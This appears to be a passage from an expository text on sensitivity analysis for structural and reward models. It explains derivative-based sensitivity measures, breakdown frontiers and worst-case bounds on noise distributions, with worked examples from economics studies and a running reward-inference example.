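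Most models have no formula for the estimate, so a computer has to search for the best fit, sometimes for days. Economists have worked out how to compute the derivative from the fitted model without repeating the search.

### From a violated condition to a biased estimate

Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2014), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, supplied the formula that the later measures build on. In their setting, a modeller estimates parameters θ by matching the model's predictions to features of the data. The gaps between the two form a list ĝ(θ), whose entries economists call moments. The estimate θ̂ minimises ĝ(θ)′Wĝ(θ), a sum of squared gaps weighted by the matrix W. The running example has one moment, the observed log-odds minus β(γ¹⁰r − 1), and the estimate of r makes it zero.

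If the model's assumptions are correct, the moments average zero at the true parameters θ₀. If an assumption fails, they average something else, and the estimate shifts to absorb the difference. To find the size of the shift, let G be the matrix of derivatives of the moments with respect to θ. At the best fit, G′Wĝ(θ̂) = 0. Near the truth, ĝ(θ̂) is approximately ĝ(θ₀) + G(θ̂ − θ₀). Substituting and solving gives

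θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ Λĝ(θ₀), with Λ = −(G′WG)⁻¹G′W.

Each entry of Λ is the bias in one parameter per unit of violation in one moment. In the running example, G = −βγ¹⁰ = −0.599, so Λ = 1.67. If the person tends to pick whichever option comes first on the screen, and this adds 0.1 to the log-odds of waiting, the estimate of r is about 0.17 too high.

For linear regression, the formula reduces to the standard omitted-variable bias formula. Andrews and colleagues prove the general version for violations that shrink as the sample grows, which keeps the bias comparable in size to the sampling error. Computing Λ takes almost no extra work, because modellers already need G and W for their standard errors.

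One of their applications is a model of charitable giving by DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), who sent solicitors door to door. People may give because they care about the charity or because refusing is uncomfortable, and the model is meant to separate these motives. It assumes that social pressure falls as the gift grows and disappears at $10, so a cluster of $10 gifts counts as evidence of pressure. For one charity, the estimated pressure was 14 cents per dollar, with a standard error of 8 cents.

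Suppose 1% of households give $10 simply because it is a convenient amount of cash. Among households that received a flyer warning of the visit, the model predicts that 4.51% give something and 0.56% give exactly $10. The habit therefore raises the share giving $10 by 0.01 × (0.0451 − 0.0056), or about 0.0004. The entry of Λ for this moment is 7.455, so the moment contributes 0.0029 to the bias. The contributions of all the moments add up to 0.008, which means the model overstates social pressure by about 5%. If 10% of households had the habit, the overstatement would be more than half of the estimate.

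A reader can do this arithmetic from published numbers, without the data or code, even for a habit the modellers never considered. Andrews and colleagues regard this as the main reason to publish Λ. Publishing it would be just as useful for a reward model, for example to a reader who suspects that its raters favour the response on the left.

They also distinguish sensitivity from identification. A model is either identified or not, while Λ describes how a particular estimator uses the data and exists only if the model is identified. A modeller cannot measure sensitivity by dropping a moment and refitting, because the resulting change depends both on how sensitive the estimate is to that moment and on how badly the moment is violated. If a model has more moments than it needs and fits them all exactly, dropping one does not change the estimate, even though a different value for that moment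 would have.

### From an assumed parameter to an estimate

An assumed parameter such as γ affects the estimate by changing what the model predicts, and therefore the moments. Write η for the assumed parameters and D for the derivatives of the moments with respect to η, holding θ fixed. Since Λ converts changes in moments into changes in estimates, Jørgensen proposes the measure

∂θ̂/∂η ≈ ΛD.

In the running example, the derivative of the moment with respect to γ is D = −10βγ⁹r = −21.05. Multiplying by Λ = 1.67 gives −35.2, as before. The result is exact because the model fits its only moment perfectly. A model with more moments than parameters usually can't fit every moment perfectly, and the exact derivative then has extra terms that multiply the remaining gaps by second derivatives of the moments. Jørgensen also gives this longer formula and calls it robust to misspecification.

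He tested both formulas on a model of household saving by Gourinchas and Parker (2002). The model uses average consumption at each age from 26 to 65 to estimate how patient and how risk-averse American households are. It takes other quantities as given, including the interest rate, the variances of income shocks and households' initial wealth. Gourinchas and Parker had checked the effect of changing some of these, such as the variances, but not the interest rate.

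The interest rate mattered most for estimated risk aversion. Refitting the model with an interest rate 1% higher (in relative terms) lowered estimated risk aversion by 0.95%. The short formula predicted a fall of 1.37%, and the long one 0.69%. Jørgensen calls the short formula a quite good approximation, but here it overshoots by 44%. The interest rate still ranks first under both formulas and in the refits, and a modeller deciding which assumption to examine next mainly needs the ranking. The short formula took about 0.7 minutes for all the assumed parameters, compared with 17 minutes for refitting.

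The time saved matters more for larger models. Jørgensen also applied the short formula to a model by Oswald (2019) of home ownership and migration, which has 19 estimated and 8 assumed parameters and is too slow to refit repeatedly. Oswald estimated how much people value the option to move to another region. The elasticity of this estimate is 1.35 with respect to assumed risk aversion and −0.52 with respect to the assumed persistence of income shocks.

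### Sensitivity of the quantity that matters

Modellers usually want to know something other than the parameters themselves, such as the effect of a policy. Let h(θ, η) be this target quantity. An assumption can affect it directly and through the estimates, so its total derivative is

∂h/∂η + (∂h/∂θ)(∂θ̂/∂η).

The two parts can cancel. Gourinchas and Parker's main conclusion was that young households save mostly as a buffer against bad luck, and older ones mostly for retirement. Jørgensen measured the gap between the two kinds of saving at age 30. When he raised the interest rate by 1% and refitted the model, the gap changed by only about 0.01%, because the new estimates of patience and risk aversion offset the new interest rate. When he raised the interest rate but kept the old estimates, the gap changed by 1%, more than 80 times as much. Modellers sometimes use this second calculation as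 a quick sensitivity check, but here it would have made the gap look far more sensitive to the interest rate than it was.

The same thing happens in the running example, where the value of waiting today, γ¹⁰r, equals 2 for every γ as long as the modeller refits r. The value's elasticity with respect to γ is therefore zero, although the elasticity of r is −10. Changing γ without refitting r would give an elasticity of +10 for the value.

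### Assumptions that are not numbers

It is less obvious how to take a derivative with respect to a noise assumption. Jørgensen embeds the fitted model in a more general one with an extra parameter, which equals zero in the fitted model. The modeller needs the general model to compute D but never has to fit it.

Suppose, for example, that the person in the running example answers at random a fraction ε of the time. The probability of waiting becomes (1 − ε)P + ε/2, where P is the logit probability, and the original model is the case ε = 0. The derivative of r with respect to ε is

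(P − 0.5) / [P(1 − P)βγ¹⁰] = 1.96.

If one answer in ten is random, this predicts that r rises from 3.34 to 3.54. The exact figure is 3.57.

### When people plan ahead

In most dynamic models, unlike in the running example, people also anticipate their own later choices. Changing γ therefore changes both the estimated reward and, through the smooth Bellman equation, the value V of every state.

Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treats the Bellman equation as a constraint. The modeller chooses θ and V to maximise the likelihood L(θ, V; η), subject to V = F(θ, V; η), where F is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. At the best fit, the Lagrangian's derivatives with respect to θ and V are zero, and the Bellman equation is satisfied. Differentiating these conditions with respect to η gives a system of linear equations for the changes in θ, V and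 the Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the maximised likelihood. With n states and k parameters in θ, each assumed parameter in η requires solving one system of 2n + k equations.

Lau applied the method to Rust's (1987) model of Harold Zurcher, a manager who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Replacing an engine is expensive, but maintenance costs rise with mileage. With 90 mileage levels and two cost parameters, the system has 182 equations. Lau fitted the model at six discount factors and predicted how much welfare would rise if maintenance became 10% cheaper.

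| γ | Replacement cost | Its elasticity to γ | Rise in welfare | Its elasticity to γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.98 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 8.15 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.13 |
| 0.95 | 8.57 | 1.57 | 0.37 | 5.94 |
| 0.99 | 9.64 | 4.89 | 0.93 | 77 |
| 0.999 | 10.15 | 6.54 | 7.48 | 974 |
| 0.9999 | 10.21 | 6.74 | 73.09 | 9,973 |

The replacement cost depends only moderately on γ, and a linear prediction for a γ lower by 0.01 is never off by more than about 1.2%. For the rise in welfare, a linear prediction can be badly wrong. Extrapolating from γ = 0.9999, the value Rust used for his main results, to γ = 0.9899 predicts a welfare change of about −7,200, while the correct figure is about +0.92.

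Lau explains that a value function adds up discounted payoffs over an infinite future. A gain of b in every period is worth b/(1 − γ) in total, and the elasticity of this sum with respect to γ is γ/(1 − γ), or 9,999 at γ = 0.9999. Almost all of the sensitivity in the last column therefore comes from adding up more of the future. Multiplying Lau's totals by 1 − γ turns them into gains per period, which fall only from 0.0093 at γ = 0.99 to 0.0073 at γ = 0.9999. A linear prediction of the gain per period, starting from γ = 0.9999, is within about 1% of the correct value at γ = 0.9899. A modeller can therefore safely use the derivative here for the gain per period, but not for the total.

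### Reward models fitted by maximum likelihood

Builders usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which has no explicit list of features to match. However, at the best fit the derivative of the average log-likelihood L with respect to each parameter is zero. Statisticians call these derivatives scores, and they can serve as the moments. There are exactly as many scores as parameters, so the weights W cancel. The matrix G becomes H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and Λ = −H⁻¹. Jørgensen's measure is then

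∂θ̂/∂η = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂η.

Lau derives the same formula for models without a separate constraint. It is exact, because no gaps remain at the best fit.

Take a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a response's length and accuracy. For each comparison, let x be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let P = σ(βθ·x) be the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made. The average score is the mean of β(1 − P)x, and H is minus the mean of β²P(1 − P)xx′. Working out the mixed derivative for β gives

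∂θ̂/∂β = −θ̂/β.

Every weight has an elasticity of −1, so changing β only rescales the reward. In the running example the elasticity was −0.5, because there β rescales only the difference in value between waiting and the immediate option, and that difference is half of the total value of waiting.

Random answers have a less uniform effect. If raters answer at random a fraction ε of the time, then at ε = 0 and β = 1 the mixed derivative is minus the mean of

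x(1 − P)/(2P).

The factor multiplying x is 0.06 when the model gave the rater's choice a 90% probability, 0.5 when it gave 50%, and 49.5 when it gave 1%. A few comparisons in which raters chose a response to which the model gave a very low probability can therefore account for most of the dependence on ε. Some of these choices may be careless, while others may reveal something people want that the model does not capture. A builder could have someone review these comparisons.

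When a model has only a few weights, H is small enough to invert quickly, but a neural network with billions of parameters requires other methods.

### Choosing which parameters to fix

Derivatives with respect to γ, β and ε are in different units and hard to compare. Alegre Canton (2026), in *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models*, combines them into one number, using a plausible range for each assumed parameter. For a single target quantity, the modeller multiplies each derivative by the width of the parameter's range, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root. Multiplying by √m, where m is the number of assumed parameters, gives the statistic K. (With several target quantities, the largest singular value of the matrix of products replaces the square root of the sum.)

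K measures how much small errors in the assumed parameters can bias the target in the worst case. If each error is measured as a fraction of its parameter's range and the root-mean-square of these fractions is at most ε, the largest possible bias is about εK.

In the running example, if γ ranges from 0.90 to 0.99 and β from 0.5 to 2, the products are −35.2 × 0.09 = −3.16 and −1.67 × 1.5 = −2.51, which gives K = 5.7. Errors of 5% of each range could therefore move r by about 0.29 in either direction.

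Alegre Canton uses K mainly to decide which parameters to assume and which to estimate. One example is a model of a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. It has an entry cost, a fixed cost of operating and a scrap value that it receives on leaving. Data on entry and exit cannot identify all three, so the modeller has to fix one. Of the 14 studies Alegre Canton lists, ten fixed the scrap value and four the fixed cost. The modeller wants to predict the probability that the firm operates after the government introduces a 20% tax on operating profits. In Alegre Canton's plots, this prediction hardly changes when the assumed scrap value is wrong, but changes steeply when the assumed fixed cost is wrong.

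Potential shaping explains the difference. With a discount factor of 0.95, the data are equally consistent with a scrap value that is lower by 1 and a fixed cost that is higher by 0.05, once the entry cost adjusts too. A modeller who gets the scrap value wrong by 1 will therefore misjudge the fixed cost by 0.05. The tax is 20% of profits after the fixed cost, so it introduces an error of 20% of 0.05, or 0.01 per period of operation. Getting the fixed cost wrong by 1 introduces an error of 0.2, 20 times as large.

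In the running example, the modeller faces a similar choice if they also observe the person waiting 83% of the time when the delay is only five periods. Two observations are enough to estimate r together with either γ or β. With the same ranges as before and equal weight on the two log-odds, K is 5.1 if the modeller fixes both γ and β. It falls to 3.6 if the modeller fixes β and estimates γ, but rises to 10.2 if the modeller fixes γ and estimates β. Dropping the assumption about β makes the result more fragile because these two observations do not distinguish β from γ well. An error of 0.01 in γ shifts the estimate of β by roughly 0.5, and the estimate of r has to shift with it.

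Alegre Canton's main application is a study of monetary policy by Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), who estimated how much announcements by the US Federal Reserve change people's beliefs about the economy. They put this "information effect" at 0.675. Alegre Canton kept their model and data and varied only which of ten parameters to fix. Sixty combinations passed a check that the remaining parameters could be estimated reliably from the data.

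| Choice of fixed parameters | K | Information effect with errors of 5% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 0.06 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Nakamura and Steinsson's | 1.82 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Most sensitive | 11.07 | 0.12 to 1.23 |

Nakamura and Steinsson's choice failed the check, so it is not among the sixty. The most fragile combinations fixed how long monetary shocks last. In simulations with 150 observations and errors of 5%, the bias under the original choice was about 22 times that under the least sensitive one. Raising the sample to 500 observations cut the variance sharply but left the bias under the original choice almost unchanged.

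These rankings depend on the parameter ranges, which the modeller chooses by judgement. Alegre Canton allowed the discount factor to vary only between 0.987 and 0.997, while the parameters for the persistence of shocks could take any value from 0 to 1. An error of 5% of the range is therefore 0.0005 for the discount factor and 0.05 for the persistence parameters. The least sensitive combination fixes the discount factor, and it remains the least sensitive until the lower end of the discount factor's range drops to about 0.94, which would imply an annual interest rate of around 25%. Macroeconomists can rule this out from actual interest rates, but builders of reward models have no such benchmark for how individuals discount. Lau cites Kong and colleagues (2022), who estimated discount factors for consumer goods ranging from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter.

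Maximum likelihood complicates the method because each additional parameter the modeller estimates adds its own score to the list of moments. Alegre Canton extends the method to this case by evaluating the derivatives at a point where every parameter's score averages zero, including the scores of parameters the modeller will fix.

### Where the derivatives mislead

A derivative is reliable only in a small neighbourhood, and a modeller cannot tell from the derivative alone how small. In an online appendix, Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) compared their predictions with refits of a model of the American car market under four possible failures of its assumptions. The model estimates an average markup of 0.33, so about a third of a car's price is profit over the cost of making it. In one of the four cases, each car that a rival removes from its range raises a firm's own costs by 1% of the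 average price. The bias in the markup predicted from Λ was +0.21, but refitting gave −0.19. One of the other three predictions also had the wrong sign, but in that case the difference was within sampling error.

A modeller has to judge the size of a change by its effect on the moments. Even a 1% change can have a large effect, because it applies to every rival car and the number of rival cars has a standard deviation of about 24.

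The linear approximation is even less accurate in the running example with two delays. If the modeller fixes γ and estimates β and r, the exact estimate of r grows without limit as γ falls from 0.95 towards 0.912, while the linear prediction reaches only 7.6. Below 0.912, no positive β fits both observations, so 0.90, which seemed a reasonable lower end for the range, is incompatible with the data. Lau also computes bounds over a range of discount factors without relying on a linear approximation.

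Local sensitivity measures also depend on the modeller's choice of parameters and units. With elasticities of −10 for γ and −0.5 for β, r seems far more sensitive to discounting than to rationality. But another modeller could describe the same impatience with a discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A γ of 0.95 corresponds to a ρ of about 5.3%, and the elasticity of r with respect to ρ is only 0.5, the same size as for β. Both figures are correct, but a 1% change in γ is a large change in impatience, about a fifth of the distance from 0.95 to 1, while a 1% change in ρ is tiny. Similarly, Andrews and colleagues note that the entries of Λ change if a modeller measures a moment in euros instead of dollars. The predicted bias from a specific violation stays the same, but any ranking of the moments by importance can change.

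All of these measures also require a unique best fit that moves smoothly as the assumptions change. Lau assumes this for every value of the fixed parameters. When the data do not identify the reward, the matrix G′WG has no inverse and Λ does not exist. This happens in the earlier version of the running example with an unknown payoff a after five periods.

Machine-learning engineers often get around such problems by adding a penalty on large weights, which picks out one solution from the many that fit. With a very small penalty on a² + r², the solution is a = 1.62 and r = 1.25. The derivative now exists, and the elasticity of r with respect to γ is −3.7 instead of −10. The penalty, which is one more assumption, makes the reward look less dependent on the discount factor, even though the data are the same and the modeller knows no more about the person.

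## Breakdown points and worst-case bounds

A derivative measures how fast an estimate changes, but not whether the change would alter a decision. Suppose a builder puts the reward from the running example into a system that must choose, on the person's behalf, between the delayed option and a new one worth 2.5 now. The system discounts by a factor of 0.99 per period. Under the central assumptions, γ = 0.95 and β = 1, r is 3.34. The delayed option is then worth 0.99¹⁰ × 3.34 = 3.02 to the system, so it waits. The builder can ask how wrong an assumption would have to be for the system to choose differently.

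The system waits as long as 0.99¹⁰r is more than 2.5, which means r must be more than 2.76. Substituting r = (1 + 1/β)/γ¹⁰ turns this into a condition on the assumptions:

(1 + 1/β)(0.99/γ)¹⁰ > 2.5.

With β = 1, the condition holds only while the assumed γ is below 0.968. With γ = 0.95, it holds only while β is below 1.53. These two limits are breakdown points, the smallest departures from an assumption at which a stated conclusion no longer holds.

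A breakdown point, unlike an elasticity, means the same thing however the modeller expresses the parameter. For example, a discount factor γ of 0.968 and a discount rate of 3.3% per period are the same assumption.

### From breakdown points to frontiers

Economists usually credit the idea to Horowitz and Manski (1995), who studied data in which some observations are unreliable. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, but some of the answers are worthless. If 20 worthless answers all happened to favour A, the other 80 would split evenly. The conclusion that most people prefer A therefore survives as long as fewer than 20% of the answers are worthless. Recruiting more raters would not raise this limit if 60% of them still chose A. (In robust statistics, "breakdown point" has a different meaning, the share of bad data that can make an estimator's result arbitrarily wrong.)

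Masten and Poirier (2020), in *Inference on breakdown frontiers*, extend the idea to several assumptions at once. They measure how far the modeller relaxes each assumption, with zero meaning that it holds exactly. For each combination of relaxations, they find the identified set, which contains every value of the target quantity compatible with the data and the relaxed assumptions. The robust region consists of all combinations where the conclusion holds for every value in the identified set, and its boundary is the breakdown frontier.

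Outside the robust region, the conclusion may still be true, but the identified set contains some values consistent with it and some that contradict it, so Masten and Poirier call the evidence inconclusive. A stronger conclusion has a smaller robust region, and a conclusion that fails under the original assumptions has none.

In the running example, each pair of γ and β gives a single r, so crossing the frontier reverses the decision. The frontier is

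β = 1 / [2.5(γ/0.99)¹⁰ − 1].

| Assumed γ | The system waits if β is below |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | any value |
| 0.92 | 4.98 |
| 0.94 | 2.05 |
| 0.95 | 1.53 |
| 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |

Reporting only two separate breakdown points would give a builder too much confidence. A γ of 0.959 is halfway from 0.95 to its breakdown point, and a β of 1.26 is halfway from 1 to its own. Neither change alone alters the decision, but together they reduce r to 2.72, and the system takes the immediate option. The frontier also shows how the assumptions trade off. For example, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers the breakdown point for β from 1.53 to 1.19.

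A breakdown point can exist even when the data do not identify the reward, a case where local sensitivity measures fail. In one version of the example, waiting may also bring a payoff a after five periods. With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, many pairs of a and r fit the choices, and the value of waiting to the system is 3.02 − 0.218a. The system waits for every pair in which a is below 2.39. At that limit r would be only 0.25, so the person would be waiting almost entirely for the earlier payoff. A builder who can rule this out can rely on the decision without knowing r, but if the builder cannot limit a, the choices don't support either decision.

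If a is added as a third assumption, the frontier becomes a surface. Masten and Poirier discuss frontiers in more than two dimensions in their *Supplement to “Inference on breakdown frontiers”* (2020).

### Estimating a frontier from data

The frontier depends on the data, so it has sampling error too. With only 1,000 choices in the running example, the breakdown point for γ is 0.962 or higher at a one-sided 95% confidence level. The limit is one-sided because the danger is overstating how much error the conclusion can withstand.

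Masten and Poirier do the same for a whole frontier. They illustrate the method with a survey of young men in northern Uganda, where a rebel group had abducted tens of thousands of young people and forced them to fight. Blattman and Annan (2010) had used the survey to study how abduction affected the men's later lives. They argued that abduction was close to random among men of similar age and household size, citing former rebel leaders who described raiding whatever homesteads they came across.

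Masten and Poirier relax this assumption with a number c. They allow a man's chance of abduction, given what he would earn, to differ by up to c from the chance given only his age and household size. With c = 0, abduction is random among men of the same age and household size.

Their second assumption is rank invariance, which holds if each man would be at the same percentile of wages with or without abduction. Researchers need an assumption of this kind to estimate what share of men would earn more without abduction, because nobody observes the same man's wage both ways. Masten and Poirier let rank invariance fail in any way for a share t of the men.

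To estimate the frontier, Masten and Poirier first estimate the distribution of wages in each group and the chance of abduction at each combination of age and household size. They use these estimates to calculate the lowest share of men who could benefit from avoiding abduction, given c and t. For each c, they find the t at which this lowest share equals the share in the conclusion. They resample the data to get a lower confidence band, which would lie entirely on or below the true frontier in about 95% of repeated samples. The ordinary bootstrap does not work because the formulas for the lowest share contain maxima and minima, which have kinks. They use a modified version with a step size that the researcher must choose, and they warn that for some conclusions the band varies substantially with that choice.

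Their sample contains 448 men with positive wages, 288 of whom the rebels had abducted. If both assumptions hold exactly, average log wages are 0.21 higher without abduction (standard error 0.11), and 67% of men would earn more without it. Three conclusions about that share turn out very differently:

- At least 10% of men would earn more. If abduction was random, this holds even when rank invariance fails for everyone. If c is as large as 0.06, it still holds when rank invariance fails for up to 70% of them.
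- At least 25% would earn more. If abduction was random, rank invariance can fail for about 70% of the men. If rank invariance holds for everyone, c can be about 0.10.
- At least half would earn more. If abduction was random, rank invariance can fail for about 25% of the men. At c = 0.03, it must hold for every one of them.

Masten and Poirier conclude that the data do not definitively support the claim about half the men, even though the estimate of 67% is well above half. The conclusion that avoiding abduction does not lower average log wages is also fragile. This conclusion does not depend on rank invariance, so it has a single breakdown point, at c = 0.041.

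Recent work has extended the method to other research designs. Picchetti (2025), in *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes*, re-examined Angrist and Evans's (1998) study of how family size affects women's employment. Angrist and Evans had treated whether parents' children were the same sex as a near-random influence on family size. Picchetti's estimated breakdown values for the effect on employment are not statistically different from zero, so even a tiny departure from randomness might overturn the conclusion.

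### Bounds over a range of discount factors

Finding a breakdown point in a large model could require refitting it at hundreds of values of γ. Lau shows how to avoid most of these refits when the target quantity only rises or only falls as γ increases (that is, when it is monotone in γ). Fitting the model at the two ends of a range then gives the target's smallest and largest values in that range.

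Monotonicity also lets the modeller find the breakdown point easily by bisection. In Lau's fits of the bus-engine model, the estimated replacement cost is 8.57 at γ = 0.95 and 9.64 at γ = 0.99. Suppose a conclusion requires the cost to be below 9. The modeller fits the model at the midpoint, γ = 0.97, keeps the half of the interval in which the cost crosses 9, and repeats. Nine fits locate the breakdown point to within 0.0001, while a grid search at that spacing would take about 400.

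Lau gives conditions under which monotonicity is certain. The simplest applies when one action resets the state, as replacing an engine does. Fix the reward for replacement at zero in every state. As γ rises, the inferred reward for keeping an engine at mileage x then changes at the constant rate

Σ p(x′ | x, keep) log π(replace | x′) − log π(replace | new engine).

The inferred reward for keeping an engine changes with the discount factor γ at a rate equal to the average log-probability of replacing the engine next period, minus the log-probability of replacing a new one. If managers are least likely to replace new engines, this rate is never negative, so the inferred reward never falls as γ rises. A manager who cares more about future costs but still keeps an old engine must be getting more from keeping it. Before fitting any rewards, a modeller can check from the observed choices whether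 managers are least likely to replace new engines.

In Lau's bus data, the estimated replacement cost rises throughout as the discount factor γ increases, and the maintenance cost falls. Discount factors from 0.7 to 0.95 give a replacement cost between 7.81 and 8.57. These bounds depend on the range of discount factors considered, because at Rust's value of 0.9999 the replacement cost is 10.21.

Predictions under new conditions may not be monotone in γ even when the inferred rewards are. Lau predicted how often the manager would replace engines if maintenance became 10% cheaper, and at some mileages the predicted probability both rises and falls as γ increases. A higher γ lowers the inferred maintenance cost and raises the inferred replacement cost, which both favour keeping the engine. But it also gives more weight to the future cost of running a worn engine, which favours replacing it.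 Checking only the two ends of a range of γ could therefore miss the largest or smallest prediction, although the predicted probabilities varied little in this case.

For such targets, Lau searches over the discount factor γ, the rewards and the state values together to find the target's largest and smallest values. The search is subject to the Bellman equation and the same zero-derivative conditions that define the best fit in Lau's local method, so the modeller doesn't have to fit the model separately at each γ. For engines at the highest mileage, the predicted chance of replacement under cheaper maintenance lies between 0.078 and 0.110 for γ from 0.7 to 0.95. Finding both bounds took 58 seconds. The search can stop at a local optimum, so Lau suggests starting it from several points.

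### The worst case for the noise assumption

A noise assumption is harder to relax than a discount factor because the true distribution of errors could have any shape. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, find the smallest and largest values a target quantity can take when the distribution lies within a neighbourhood of the assumed one. The modeller uses the noise assumption both to infer rewards from choices and to predict what people would do under new conditions. Christensen and Connault vary the distribution in both steps and consider only distributions that reproduce the observed choices.

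The neighbourhood contains every distribution within δ of the assumed one, as measured by a divergence such as the KL divergence. The modeller can add restrictions, for example that errors average to zero or that the noise affects all options alike.

The search has two parts. In the inner part, the rewards stay fixed and the computer looks for the distribution that makes the target as small as possible. A distribution has infinitely many values to choose, but the answer has a known form. Write k(u) for the target's value when the shocks are u, g(u) for the list of features that must match the data, and P for their observed values. With KL divergence, Christensen and Connault (2019) show in an earlier version of the paper that the smallest average of k is the maximum, over η > 0 and λ, of

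−η log E[exp(−(k(u) + λ·g(u))/η)] − ηδ − λ·P,

where E is an average over the assumed distribution. The computer now has to find only η and one multiplier in λ for each feature. The problem is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a false optimum. In the outer part, the computer repeats this calculation for different rewards and keeps the most extreme result.

In a dynamic model, the features include the choice probabilities and the Bellman equations before and after the change in conditions. Christensen and Connault applied the method to welfare in Rust's bus-engine model and to a model of marriage, and they report that each had several hundred features to match. According to their *Supplement to “Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness”* (2023), each inner search in the marriage model took less than 0.6 seconds at the original parameter estimates, and the outer search typically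 took at most a few minutes.

The welfare measure in the bus-engine application depends on the shocks only through the fitted parameters and state values, which simplifies the computation. For each candidate set of parameters, the computer finds the smallest divergence at which some shock distribution fits the observed choices, and keeps the candidate if that divergence is at most δ.

The same shortcut works by hand in the running example. Let U be the shock in favour of the immediate option minus the shock in favour of waiting. The person waits when U is less than γ¹⁰r − 1. Gumbel shocks make U logistic, and with γ = 0.95 and β = 1 the threshold is 1. For the system to change its decision, r must fall to 2.76, which lowers the threshold to 0.655. The logistic distribution puts 65.8% of its probability below 0.655, but the person waits 73.1% of the time. The smallest change that closes this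 gap scales up the probability below the threshold and scales down the probability above it, each by a constant factor. Its divergence from the logistic distribution is

0.731 log(0.731/0.658) + 0.269 log(0.269/0.342) = 0.012 nats.

This is the breakdown point for the noise assumption. The distribution that attains it is peculiar because its density drops suddenly exactly where the decision changes. It also gives the person a tendency to wait that is unrelated to the prize. If the builder assumes that the shocks to the two options are interchangeable, U must be symmetric around zero, and the breakdown point rises to 0.046 nats.

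The bounds on r widen as δ grows. For symmetric distributions within 0.01 nats of the logistic, r lies between 3.06 and 3.65. Within 0.1 nats, it lies between 2.54 and 4.43. Christensen and Connault show that, when δ is small, the bounds move away from the original estimate in proportion to √δ, so dividing δ by four halves the distance between them. In the running example, this local approximation is 3.34 ± 3.0√δ. At 0.1 nats it gives 2.39 to 4.29, which is too low at both ends because the approximation places both bounds equally far from the original estimate. In the 2019 version of their paper, Christensen and Connault also report important asymmetries in their dynamic-choice example that a local analysis could miss.

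The marriage application shows why the modeller should let the fitted parameters adjust. Christensen and Connault revisited estimates by Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss (2017) of how much finishing college adds to a person's gains from marriage. When they varied the distribution but kept the original parameter estimates, even large neighbourhoods gave bounds only about as wide as those for δ = 0.01 with adjustable parameters. Keeping the old estimates made this result look too robust, whereas in Jørgensen's study of household saving it had made the conclusion look too fragile.

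Other economists relax assumptions about the rewards instead of the noise. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive bounds for predictions that choice data do not uniquely determine. Relaxing both sets of assumptions in a large reward model would be demanding. *Distributional Robustness*, which builds on Christensen and Connault's approach, notes that the shape and smoothness of the worst-case distribution in dynamic models are usually unknown in advance. The computer must also recalculate averages as the distribution changes during the search.

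### How large is a large departure?

A breakdown point of 0.046 nats is hard to interpret, because a neighbourhood's size has no natural scale. Masten and Poirier acknowledge that this is an old and unsettled problem in sensitivity analysis. They add that a conclusion can be robust under one measure of departure and fragile under another.

Masten and Poirier judge a breakdown point by comparing it with variation in the data. In the Ugandan survey, they calculated how much the estimated chance of abduction changes when they ignore one of the two background variables. Ignoring age changes it by up to 0.0625, and ignoring household size by up to 0.0403. The breakdown point for average wages, 0.041, is below the first figure and barely above the second. An unobserved influence as strong as age could therefore overturn the conclusion, and after allowing for sampling error they judge it not robust.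 The comparison depends on which variables a survey records, and almost any conclusion would look robust if the survey recorded only trivial influences.

For a noise distribution, a builder can compare the breakdown point with the distance to a familiar alternative. In the running example, a normal distribution with the same variance is about 0.01 nats from the logistic distribution. The breakdown point among symmetric distributions is more than four times as far away, so no symmetric distribution as close as the normal can change the system's decision. Without the symmetry restriction, the breakdown point is 0.012 nats, only slightly farther than the normal distribution, so the builder's confidence depends mostly on whether the person might, for unrelated reasons, lean towards waiting.

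The choice of divergence seems to matter less when the neighbourhood is small. In the marriage application, Christensen and Connault got nearly identical bounds from three different divergences at δ = 0.01 and 0.1. At δ = 1 and above, the strictest of the three gave bounds 60–70% as wide as those from their main divergence.

A modeller can also avoid choosing a size by reporting the bounds for every δ. Christensen and Connault prove that, under mild conditions on the assumed noise distribution, the bounds approach those implied by the data and the rest of the model alone as δ grows. Some conclusions hold even without assuming a particular distribution. In the running example, a person with symmetric noise who waits more than half the time must value waiting at more than 1, so with γ = 0.95, r is always above 1.67. Waiting is then worth more than 1.51 to the system. If the alternative were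 worth 1.5 instead of 2.5, no symmetric noise distribution could change the decision.

The discount factor offers no such guarantee when the alternative is worth 2.5, because the breakdown point of 0.968 lies well inside the range that Kong and colleagues estimated for consumer goods. To defend the decision to wait, the builder would need evidence about how this person discounts this kind of prize.

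## Robustness checks by refitting the model

Most modellers check an assumption by changing it, fitting the model again and seeing whether the conclusion holds. Economists call this a robustness check. Unlike a derivative, a refit is exact however large the change, and it can test an assumption of a different form, such as hyperbolic discounting. But it covers only the values the modeller tried.

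### A few nearby values

Estimating a dynamic model once can take days or weeks, so economists typically refit it at about three discount factors near the one in their main analysis. Lau cites Barwick and Pathak (2015), Fowlie and colleagues (2016) and Igami (2017) as examples. The estimates usually move steadily in one direction as the discount factor rises, but Lau warns that this pattern may not continue outside the range the researchers tried.

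In the running example, refitting with γ at 0.94 and 0.96 gives r = 3.71 and r = 3.01. The delayed option is worth 3.36 and 2.72 to the system respectively, so it still prefers waiting to taking the option worth 2.5. The modeller could truthfully report that the decision was the same in both refits, even though the decision changes at γ = 0.968.

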